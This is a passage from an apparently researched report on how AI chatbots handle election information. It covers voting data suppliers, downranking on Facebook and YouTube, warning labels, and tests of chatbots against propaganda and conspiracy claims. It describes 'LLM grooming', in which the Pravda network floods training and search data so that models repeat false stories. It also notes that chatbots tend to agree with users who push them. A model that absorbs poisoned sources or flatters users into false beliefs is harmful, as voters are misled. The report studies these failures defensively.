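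Voters outside the US often have less to rely on. In 2024 ChatGPT directed questions about voting in the European Parliament election to the parliament's own site, and Anthropic planned a banner for Brazil in 2026. But OpenAI's voting data from Democracy Works cover only the US, and elsewhere ChatGPT relies mainly on web search. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* (2026) cites a test before Scotland's election in May 2026 in which chatbots got 34% of questions wrong. They gave the wrong election date, misstated ID rules, and often provided outdated or broken links. Broken links can mislead voters by making an answer look as if someone could check it.

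Because the large developers share a supplier, voters can also miss an error even when they check one chatbot against another. If ChatGPT and Gemini both used the same Democracy Works record, their agreement would add no evidence that the record is right. Claude's banner would send voters to the same organisation. Developers should therefore compare a sample of the supplier's records with state and county sites, particularly in the last days before an election. They should also show users which election office a fact came from, so that people can check it there.

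Government sites have weaknesses too. In July 2026, President Trump fired all the commissioners of the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that helps run Vote.gov. Huseman (2026), in *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency*, reported that this left the agency unable to act, months before the midterms. Although the firings don't make Vote.gov's information wrong, they are a reason for developers to link to the voter's own state or county election office where they can. Those offices set the local details and would be the first to know about a change.

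## Choosing which sources the model relies on

A chatbot can use official data to answer a question about a deadline, but not one about a rumour or a candidate's record. For those, it usually searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds, so its developer has to decide which pages the model should find, trust and cite. Platforms have long made similar decisions when they downrank posts, and researchers have studied the effects on a very large scale.

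### From ranked posts to retrieved pages

A feed algorithm scores each post for each user and shows the highest-scoring posts first. To downrank a post, the platform lowers its score. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Facebook did this in 2020. If fact-checkers rated two of a Page's posts false within 90 days, Facebook made the Page's later posts less visible. For Groups, the threshold was three posts.

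The developer of a chatbot that searches the web can do something similar at several points. Before release, the developer can leave unreliable sites out of the model's training text. When the model searches the web to answer a user's question, the developer can rank some pages lower in the results or exclude them. The model then reads a few pages, and its training can influence how much it relies on each one. Finally, it writes an answer and cites some of what it read.

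Excluding a source hides it more completely in a chatbot than in a social media feed. A user can still reach a downranked post by scrolling far enough, but a page the model never reads can't affect its answer.

However, a chatbot needs sources that are relevant to the user's question. When Facebook downranks a false story about ballots, it can show a holiday photo instead. A chatbot asked about that story needs pages that cover it, and if only propaganda sites do, the developer has nothing better to rank above them.

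### Facebook's emergency changes

Facebook made 63 temporary changes around the 2020 election, which its staff called "break the glass" measures. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) uses internal documents to describe some of them. The company tried to stop recommending political groups, limited how many people members could invite to a group each day, and reduced the visibility of posts that seemed likely to incite violence. Several days after the vote, it gave more weight to its secret quality scores for news publishers. Pixel Envy's *NYT*, a blog post quoting the New York Times, reports that CNN and other large outlets became much more visible as a result.

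Some measures fell short. Facebook cut the limit on group invitations from 100 people a day to 30, but the "Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed that Donald Trump's opponents were stealing the election, kept growing. The first had more than 360,000 members when Facebook removed it on 5 November, and its supporters joined others. 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations.

González-Bailón and colleagues measured what happened to false posts between 1 July 2020 and 1 February 2021. They studied about 1.02 billion posts that US adults shared at least once in that period, and had detailed data on the 12.1 million with at least 100 reshares. About 114,000 of these widely shared posts were rated false by fact-checkers or matched a post that was.

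Between July and the start of December, the number of widely shared posts fell by about 30%, the number of political ones by about 70%, and the number of false ones by about 90%. Daily views of the false posts dropped from roughly 50 million to almost none just before Election Day. They jumped the day after the vote, declined again in late November, and rose in December as Facebook withdrew the emergency measures.

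The timing suggests that the measures worked, because both the supply of false claims and the demand for them should have grown as the election approached. But nobody can attribute the decline to any single change, because Facebook introduced many together and Meta didn't provide the further details that the academics on the study requested. The decline also began in July, while the researchers date the first period of intense measures from 9 October. González-Bailón and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bandy and Diakopoulos that examined only the boost for credible publishers and found minimal effects.

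A list of bad sources can also miss most of the bad content. Ordinary users wrote 89% of the widely shared false posts, but Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders applied only to Pages and Groups. A filter based on the researchers' own list of untrustworthy sources, which they modelled on Facebook's rule, would have missed 86% of the 114,000 false posts. Chatbots that search forums and social media have the same problem, because a rating for Reddit as a whole is little help in judging a particular post.

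### How much did the ordinary feed help?

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra et al., 2023) compared Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the same election. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta showed a random group of volunteers the newest posts first. According to Iyer, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher in the chronological feeds than in the algorithmic ones. Political knowledge and polarisation didn't change significantly.

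Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made its emergency changes in the middle of the experiment, so the comparison group didn't have the usual algorithm. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the usual algorithm protects people from misinformation. Using separate data on more than a thousand news sources, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after Election Day. The result was similar with ratings from either Media Bias/Fact Check or NewsGuard, two organisations that assess news outlets.

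A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100. The share in the algorithmic feed was 40.9% lower, or 59.1. If the emergency changes had cut that share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have scored

59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

or 22% below the chronological feed. But Election Day came 40 days into the 91-day experiment. If the changes had no effect before then, they cut the average share by only about 13%, and the ordinary algorithm would have scored about 68, or 32% below.

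On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm still did better than a chronological feed, but by only about half to three-quarters of the published figure. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and some of the 24% fall may have had other causes, so the true range is wider.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that their results might have differed if the comparison group had used another ranking system. The criticism weakens their finding about attitudes less, because if the emergency changes widened the gap between the two feeds, an effect on attitudes should have been easier to detect, and they still found none. However, the chronological feed also contained fewer uncivil posts, which might have offset the harm from the untrustworthy ones.

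A later analysis of the 2020 data, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), avoids that problem because the experiment it reports changed only how much people saw from untrustworthy sources. Meta showed volunteers about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. This had no measurable effect on their attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it.

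The change was small for most participants. The misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu puts it at about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day (*Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, UTS, 2026). Rizoiu also points out that the study treated every source the fact-checkers hadn't caught as trustworthy. By one estimate, unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the content that fact-checkers flagged.

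Ranking can affect attitudes when it changes other parts of the feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 X users. Ten days of this changed how participants felt about the other party. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* describes another study in which X's algorithm affected political views. The researchers suspect that the Facebook experiments found no effect because an algorithm's effects on users' behaviour persist after someone turns it off.

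A chatbot's choice of sources still matters. Three bad posts among 250 are easy to overlook, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour gets one answer, and a single bad page may determine it.

### YouTube's searches and recommendations

YouTube resembles a chatbot more than Facebook's feed does, because people often search it for something specific. In 2019 it began reducing recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and after the 2020 election it adopted policies against videos with false claims about the result. Such promises needed checking, because audits in 2019 and 2021 both found that YouTube's recommendations could lead viewers of conspiracy videos to more of them.

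Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, tested YouTube's election policies with 99 real users. For nine days, a browser extension ran 88 searches about the 2020 election on their accounts. It also played 45 videos that supported, opposed or were neutral about claims of fraud, and followed the automatic recommendations for five videos after each.

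For 84 of the 88 queries, YouTube's search results leaned towards videos that opposed the false claims, and Democrats and Republicans got nearly the same results. The most slanted queries, such as "dominion voter fraud", returned more debunking videos than neutral ones like "presidential election 2020". Juneja and colleagues take this as a sign that YouTube paid particular attention to searches about fraud. Another possibility is that news channels had made many videos debunking the best-known claims, so YouTube's search had plenty of good results to choose from.

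The exceptions fit this explanation. Results leaned towards misinformation for "voting machine fraud", "ballots in garbage", "ballots thrown out" and a misspelling of "stop the steal". At least two of these describe an incident in everyday words, and journalists may have covered such incidents less.

Recommendations were more mixed. Juneja and colleagues report that less than 2% of all steps between videos went from one misleading video to another. A viewer would probably care more about the chance that a misleading video leads straight to another one. From their figures, that chance was about 2% for Democrats, 4% for Republicans and 8% for independents in sequences that began with a misleading video. In sequences that began with a debunking video, about half the debunking videos led to another debunking video.

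The audit has no earlier measurement to compare with, so it can't show how much YouTube's policies contributed to the results. The results also describe YouTube before June 2023, when it relaxed its rules and stopped removing videos that promoted election falsehoods (PolitiFact, 2023).

### How chatbots handled foreign propaganda

The platform evidence suggests that a chatbot with good sources should handle famous falsehoods well and obscure ones less well. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard. They chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, and asked the six most used chatbots in the US two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. When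 asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it was right from the start, analysed the claim accurately and reached the correct conclusion.

The chatbots also let false stories go unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though NPR scored the search engines leniently. It counted a page of results as a success if it had even one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the falsehood, though a user might click on a different link.

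AI search summaries did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed more often than not. Microsoft said that its AI answers were grounded in search results, which doesn't help if the results are bad. After NPR shared the questions that Bing had failed, Bing no longer produced summaries for them. That protects people who ask those exact questions, but it doesn't show that Bing would handle new false stories better.

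Google objected that such questions are rare. That is a fair reason not to treat the failure rate as typical of everyday use, but this safeguard is meant to handle false stories during an election campaign. The questions were all in English and concerned foreign propaganda, so the results are weaker evidence about American rumours or voters who use other languages.

A reputable name can mislead a model. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video imitating the magazine that pro-Russian sites had spread. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation. A high rating for *Le Point* would have made this mistake worse, because the model first needed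 to check whether the magazine had published the story.

Good sources don't guarantee a good answer either. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources.

State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. The sources may have misled the model, but this could also be a selection effect. When few reliable outlets have covered a story, it is harder to debunk, and state media make up more of the search results.

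### Propaganda written for models

Some propagandists now seem to write mainly for AI models. In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on developing a multilingual model, says this "Pravda network" published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The apparent aim was to flood models' training data, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming. In a 2025 audit, Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

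In NPR's 2026 test, the chatbots failed to debunk only about a quarter of the stories, even though NPR counted partly right answers as failures. An improvement since the earlier audit is plausible but not established, because the two tests used different stories and different sets of chatbots.

Neither figure shows how the falsehoods reached the models. A model may have learned a false story in training or found it while searching, and a developer needs to know which, because the remedies differ. Removing the Pravda sites from the training text won't stop a model from finding them through a search engine. The stories in NPR's test were less than eight months old, so the chatbots probably found many of them through search. A developer can check by asking the same questions with web access switched off.

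*TildeOpen LLM*'s developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They also filtered Russian-language text on certain topics. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissent on these topics, so the amount of pro-government text reflects what people are allowed to publish rather than what most of them think.

The language of the question can affect the answer in other ways. A study in *Nature*, which NPR describes, found that models answered more positively about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries that have little media freedom. But the community a model is adapted for is a poor guide to how it will behave. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open models built on the same base but further trained for different languages. On ten disputed claims about the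 war, the model for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, while the model for Russian users rejected it most strongly.

### Why gaps in reliable coverage are the weak point

A simplified model shows why ranking works for some questions and fails for others. Suppose a chatbot gives every page equal weight, except that the developer has reduced the weight of unreliable pages to w. The share of the chatbot's evidence that comes from false pages is then

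share = (w × false pages) ÷ (w × false pages + reliable pages)

The table gives the share for different numbers of pages. The last column also treats all the false pages as copies of one story and counts them once.

| Reliable pages | False pages | No ranking (w = 1) | Downranked (w = 0.1) | Downranked, copies counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99% | 91% | 0.1% |
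| 2 | 100 | 98% | 83% | 5% |
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real models don't weigh pages this neatly, but two of the results should still hold. First, mass-produced false pages can overwhelm a modest penalty, so a developer needs to detect that 190 sites are repeating one story. Second, no penalty helps when there are no reliable pages, because even blocking the false pages completely leaves the model with nothing to read. The developer therefore has to train the model to say when it found no reliable source, instead of using whatever remains.

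Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his working paper, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

Elections regularly create such gaps. A rumour about one county's ballot boxes may spread for hours before a local reporter or election official responds, and many small races get no independent coverage. On the day after the 2020 vote, views of false posts on Facebook jumped even though the emergency measures were still in place. González-Bailón and colleagues suggest that the measures didn't suit the new claims or that enforcement couldn't keep up with them.

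A chatbot can look for evidence in many languages, which gives it an advantage over a voter with a search engine. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbotSound found and summarised the only debunking of a conspiracy theory for him, which was in Turkish. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first answer, because the second is usually better. A developer could make its chatbot do this automatically for election rumours, though this would slow its replies.

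The more lasting remedy is to fill the gaps in the available sources. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. Election offices can also publish short, dated corrections that chatbots can find the same day. Meta's decision to end its US fact-checking programme may therefore affect chatbots as well as Facebook, if fact-checkers now publish fewer articles.

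### Campaign pages and imitation newspapers

A domestic campaign can exploit the same gaps without publishing anything false. Suppose a group that opposes Measure B puts up a page titled "Is Measure B good for renters?" and fills it with short, confident answers. If no newspaper has covered the measure, a chatbot may draw most of its answer from that page. A list of sites that publish falsehoods wouldn't include the page, because every sentence on it could be accurate even though it leaves out the arguments for the measure.

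Partisan sites that pose as local newspapers are harder to handle than campaign websites. A model can recognise a campaign's website fairly easily and attribute its claims to the campaign, but an imitation newspaper conceals who is behind it. These sites appear in places that have lost their real local newspaper. They may also mix ordinary local stories with partisan ones, which makes them look more reliable to a reader or a model.

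The best defence is to judge what each page can be evidence for. A candidate's site is an excellent source for the candidate's promises but a poor one for the opponent's record. The model should look for outside confirmation of claims on a site that names no owner, staff or address, and it shouldn't count pages with the same owner as confirming one another. If the only available sources on Measure B come from its opponents, the model should state that before giving their arguments.

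### Is ranking sources a political judgement?

Critics of downranking argue that a company takes sides when it decides which outlets deserve trust, and its effects on left and right are uneven. AllSides' *Facebook opened its doors to researchers* (2023) reports on a study of 208 million US Facebook users. Among the political news pages that fact-checkers had rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers. A penalty for false stories would therefore fall almost entirely on content that conservatives read, even if the rule never mentioned politics. On YouTube, Juneja and colleagues found that eight of the ten channels that appeared for the most searches leaned left, and that CNN appeared for 62% of searches.

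An uneven effect doesn't prove bias, because outlets on one side may publish more false stories. But the 97% figure doesn't prove that they do, because it also depends on which stories the fact-checkers chose to examine.

The scores are unlikely to reflect one organisation's quirks, because different raters tend to agree. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of Russian propaganda in search results, cites work by Lin and colleagues that found a "high level of correspondence" between sets of ratings for news sites. Bagchi and colleagues' results also barely depended on whose ratings they used. However, raters with similar professional backgrounds could still share a blind spot.

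A company can't avoid the problem by declining to rank. Every search engine has to put some page first, and a chatbot can read only a few pages. Even the chronological feed, which seems the most neutral choice, showed people more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed did.

Platforms have also tried blunter measures that don't require them to judge sources. One of Facebook's emergency tools reduced the reach of any post that had passed through a long chain of reshares, regardless of its content. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist estimated that this would cut political misinformation in links by 25% and halve it in photos. The Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that removing reshared posts from people's feeds altogether reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but participants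 also knew less about the news. AI developers can't apply these measures to a chatbot because it has no reshares.

Another option is to show people the ratings and let them decide. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested this by adding credibility labels to sources in social feeds and search results. On average, the labels did little to improve what people read and didn't reduce false beliefs. A chatbot needs to make some of these judgements itself, because the model selects its sources before the user sees the citations.

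The developer can still limit the political judgement involved by matching the source to the question. Election law determines who sets a registration deadline, so preferring the county's website over a blog takes no political side. For a candidate's position, the model can use the candidate's own words and cite them as the source. For a claim that officials threw out ballots, the model should rely on court rulings and certified counts before any news outlet.

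For the remaining questions, the model has to compare news outlets. The developer should publish its criteria and let outsiders test whether it applies them equally to both parties' favourite sources. The model's answer can also show what it is based on. When NPR asked about an online petition calling for the Taiwanese president's resignation, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. A user who distrusts OpenAI's choice of sources can check a statement like that, but not a hidden ranking of outlets.

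## Warning labels and corrections of false claims

Once a chatbot has found good sources on a rumour, it still has to tell the user that the rumour is false. It can do this in three main ways. A specific label marks one claim as false or doubtful. A general caution covers everything a service shows, such as a line under every answer warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. A correction explains what is wrong with the claim and gives the facts.

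Most of Twitter's labels in 2020 were specific but didn't explain who disputed the tweet or why. Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, collected 2,244 labelled tweets, mostly from the last two months of 2020. On 58%, the label was "This claim about election fraud is disputed". Another 12% had a link to information about election security. Only 2.8% had a label stating that officials had certified Joe Biden as the winner.

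### What labels do on average

The best evidence in favour of labels is a meta-analysis, *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024), which pooled the results of 21 earlier experiments with 14,133 participants. Everyone judged a mix of true and false news posts, and a random group saw warnings from fact-checkers on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%.

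These are relative reductions. If people would otherwise believe 20% of false headlines, a 27.6% reduction brings the figure down to about 14.5%.

Among the participants who distrusted fact-checkers most, the labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. *The Psychologist* gives two possible reasons. People can accept a particular warning while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, and they may worry about their reputation if they share something with a warning on it. Martel suggested in *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) that some politically engaged Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers because they have learned that this is the expected answer, not because they feel it strongly.

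### Twitter's "disputed" labels

Experiments with Twitter's own wording have been much less encouraging. Lees, McCarter and Sarno (2022), in *Twitter’s Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, showed 318 Americans 30 headlines formatted as tweets. Ten were true, ten were false and untagged, and ten were false with the tag "This claim has been disputed". Participants found the tagged and untagged false headlines equally believable. Democrats were less willing to share the tagged ones, but Republicans were not. The paper's title also includes independents among those the tags made less willing to share, but for them the direct comparison between tagged and untagged false headlines was not statistically significant.

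The experiment could have missed a real effect because every participant saw the same ten headlines with tags and the same ten without. Lees and colleagues chose at random which ones to tag, but with so few headlines, the tagged ones could easily have been more believable even without the tags.

Blanchar and Norris avoided this problem in *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* by showing people the same posts with or without labels. Their 1,078 participants rated four posts in which Donald Trump falsely alleged fraud in the 2020 election. The labels had no detectable effect on the 290 Trump voters as a whole. They also made no difference to Biden voters, nearly all of whom rejected the claims anyway.

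Trump voters who knew a lot about politics rated labeled claims as more truthful than unlabeled ones, by about a third of a standard deviation. This looks like a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens a false belief. However, the result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjusting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.069), and only about 50 Trump voters had such high political knowledge scores. Blanchar and Norris had not predicted the result and urge caution about it. They are more confident that the labels failed to help than that they did harm.

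A second result in the same study is statistically stronger (p = 0.024). Trump voters who had doubted there was mass fraud found Trump's claims more truthful when they carried a label, while those who fully believed in the fraud did not change. The word "disputed" may partly explain this, because someone who thinks a claim is baseless could take it to mean that there are serious arguments on both sides. But Biden voters also thought the claim was baseless and didn't react this way, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

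*When Twitter fact-checks Trump's tweets, it polarizes Americans even more* (Kreps, Kriner and Christenson, 2020) also reported a backfire effect. Most later attempts to find such effects with other claims have failed, as Blanchar and Norris acknowledge. Developers therefore have little reason to withhold a correction for fear that it will backfire. They do have good reason to avoid calling a false claim "disputed".

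Nieman Lab's *Perfect moderation does not exist* (2022) describes a closer study of label wording by Orestis Papakyriakopoulos and Ellen Goodman, who analysed more than 1,200 of Trump's tweets and nearly 2.4 million replies. Labelled tweets again spread further, but the researchers attributed this to the tweets' falsity rather than the labels. Replies were less toxic when the label strongly rebutted the tweet. The researchers counted a statement that voting by mail is safe, with a link, as a strong rebuttal, and "This claim about election fraud is disputed" as a weak one. People also interacted less with a tweet when its label shared the tweet's words or topic.

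These patterns may partly be another selection effect, because Twitter chose which wording to put on each tweet. Replies also come only from people who chose to respond, and someone who replies politely may still believe the claim. The study is only weak evidence in favor of specific wording.

### What people infer from a missing label

Labels can also affect claims that don't have them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, argued that when some false headlines carry a warning, readers may assume that fact-checkers have approved the headlines without one.

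In one experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. A randomly chosen group saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.220 for accuracy among people who saw no warnings. In the group that saw warnings, the false headlines with warnings scored 0.187, and those without scored 0.229. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

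In the second experiment, 1,568 social media users decided which headlines they would consider sharing. This time the warning was the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, on three-quarters of the false headlines. Participants who saw these warnings would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the false headlines without a stamp. The control group would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines.

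We can use these results to estimate how many false headlines a platform needs to label before the benefit exceeds the harm. If it labels a share t of them, and the effects stay the same size, the average change in belief is

−0.032t + 0.011(1 − t)

Labelling would have no net effect on belief in false headlines if a platform labelled about 26% of them, and would increase belief overall if it labelled fewer. The sharing figures from the second experiment give a threshold of about 32%.

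The effects probably wouldn't stay the same size, however. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has an even chance of being true, and that fact-checkers have examined a share c of all headlines and labelled every false one they found. The chance that an unlabelled headline is true is then

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5(1 − c))

For a reader who thinks fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, an unlabelled headline has a 67% chance of being true. If the reader thinks they examine 5%, the chance is only 51%. Twitter labelled about 0.2% of US election tweets in the weeks around the 2020 vote, so a reader who understood how rare the labels were would have learned almost nothing from the absence of one. Missing labels are most likely to mislead readers when a service appears to check everything but misses a lot.

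A user might ask a chatbot in one message whether dead people voted, whether machines switched votes and whether a county counted ballots that arrived late. If the answer corrects the first two claims but doesn't address the third, the user may conclude that the third is true. This prediction comes from experiments with headlines, and it would be easy to test with chatbots.

Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy, stamping "TRUE" on most of the true headlines as well as "FALSE" on most of the false ones. The implied truth effect disappeared and even slightly reversed, because people could now tell that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. A chatbot can do the same by responding to every claim in a question and naming any that it couldn't check.

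### Why the results differ

The wording of labels explains part of the gap between the meta-analysis and the experiments on Twitter's labels. Blanchar and Norris cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which the label "rated false" reduced belief in headlines more than "disputed" did. Results from Pennycook and colleagues are consistent with this. Their red "FALSE" stamp cut sharing by 46%, while their "disputed" warning cut accuracy ratings by only 15%, though the two experiments measured different outcomes.

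Familiarity probably matters too. Participants in headline experiments are often judging a story they have never seen. By the time Blanchar and Norris showed people Trump's claims, he had been repeating them for weeks and most people had made up their minds, so a warning label could not have much effect.

The effect can also depend on who issues the warning. Martel and Rand studied labels from fact-checkers, whereas Twitter issued its own. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed, but cites a 2020 experiment in which fact-checkers' labels did more to deter people from sharing false stories than labels from news media, the public or AI. A chatbot that only declares a claim false may therefore deter less sharing than a fact-checker would, because its verdict is a label from an AI.

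The studies that found no benefit were also much smaller. An effect half the size of Martel and Rand's average could easily go undetected among 290 Trump voters.

Labels reduce belief in false claims on average, but a vague label on a famous claim by a politician the reader trusts is close to the worst case. Many false claims about elections fit this description, so a developer's short warning about claims of a stolen election would probably reduce belief by much less than 27.6%.

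### Giving people facts instead of verdicts

A correction that explains can do more, because it gives people new information. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of message about election fraud in the US and Brazil. One was a correction from credible sources speaking against their own interest, such as politicians who vouch for an election their side lost. The other was prebunking, or countering false claims before people encounter them. The prebunking messages warned that false claims about a coming election were likely and described the security measures that protect the vote.

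Prebunking and messages from credible sources both increased confidence in elections. In Brazil, where 2,949 people took part, prebunking worked better. It also helped people tell true statements about election procedures from false ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bolstering Election Credibility in the US and Brazil*. Its effects were strongest on those who were most misinformed or most inclined to believe in fraud, the same people Twitter's labels failed to persuade.

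The third experiment is the most useful for designing a chatbot's answers. Prebunking normally combines a warning that someone may try to mislead you with facts that refute the false claim. Carey and colleagues gave 2,030 Americans the facts with or without the warning. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that the version without the warning was more effective. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, explained in Notre Dame's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people told they might be misled "can become more skeptical of the message itself". His colleague Brendan Nyhan attributed the success of prebunking to "novel facts about how elections are secured" in Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025).

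A chatbot asked about mail ballots should start by explaining how officials check signatures and track envelopes. Opening with a paragraph about how much misinformation is circulating could make the rest of the answer less convincing.

Other research supports explanations, though the effects are moderate. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, an experiment in four EU countries, found that messages before or after a misleading article roughly halved the odds that people strongly agreed with its false claim, a fall of about 4 to 7 percentage points in the likelihood of agreeing. Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024) reviewed tests of nine measures against election misinformation in the US. It concluded that corrections generally work and don't make people distrust accurate information.

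The effects can also last, as Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) found in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*. AI can write the explanations, too. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) tested short AI-written arguments against five common myths about that year's US election. The arguments made people less receptive to the myths for at least a week, with no sign of a backlash. Those participants read a prepared text, whereas a chatbot has to write a correction on the spot for whatever claim the user has heard.

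### How chatbots handle false claims

The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested whether chatbots correct election falsehoods when a user wants them to agree. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories and asked about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and fake ballots that appeared after the polls closed. They took some of their material from questions people had asked Grok and other chatbots online. The study took place between February and August 2026, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

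Every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even after repeated challenges. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden, one of the researchers, said this surprised him because chatbots tend to agree with users who push them. The chatbots often praised users' patriotism or sympathised with their suspicions, but then presented the evidence against the theory. Norden thinks this is more persuasive than bluntly contradicting users.

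The details were much worse. One in three answers contained a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations. Half had at least one of these problems, so about one in six had both. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a similar error rate in a test by Forum AI, which found factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections.

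An error in an otherwise correct rebuttal does less direct harm than a wrong deadline, because the user still learns that the conspiracy theory is false. But a broken link gives a suspicious user another reason to distrust the answer. Many of the broken links led to Department of Justice or federal cybersecurity agency pages that the Trump administration had taken down. Developers could avoid showing broken links by having the chatbot check each one first.

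The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit research group, ran a larger test in June 2026. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) wrote five leading questions for each of ten states, based on local controversies over issues such as noncitizen voting and ballot drop boxes. They put each question to six models in English and Spanish, which produced 600 answers.

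| Result | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted the false or misleading claim | 91% | 89% |
| Affirmed it | 1% (4 of 300) | 2% (7 of 300) |
| Directed the user to official sources | 81% | 69% |
| Had no linked sources | about 3% | about 17% |

Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave most of the unclear English answers, hedging on 22% and 18% of the questions respectively, while no other model hedged on more than 4%. Muse Spark also directed users to reliable sources only about 40% of the time, compared with more than 90% for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

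All the models did better with specific fraud allegations from past elections than with broader worries about voting machines or noncitizens. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that journalists find broad claims harder to debunk, so the models have fewer fact-checks to draw on.

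Hedging may sometimes be right, though. North Carolina ordered a new congressional election in 2019 because a political operative's team had illegally collected absentee ballots. A chatbot that denied any such problem in the state would be wrong. The best answer would describe that case and explain why it doesn't show that fraud is widespread. A test that rewards only refutation could lead developers to make answers firmer but less accurate.

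ISD used an AI model to classify the answers and had people check only 5% of them, or about 30. The checkers agreed with the model at least 92% of the time, so the high refutation rate is credible. The model also judged that about 2% of answers introduced new false claims. Nobody checked those judgements, and the figure is far below the Brennan Center's error rate, so ISD probably missed many smaller mistakes.

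The two studies partly fill each other's gaps. ISD asked each question only once, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that a longer conversation might make the models more likely to give in. The Brennan Center pushed back repeatedly, and the chatbots did not change their position. But the Brennan Center used the best-known national conspiracy theories, while ISD included state controversies. Neither study measured whether anyone changed their mind after reading the answers.

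### A caution on every answer

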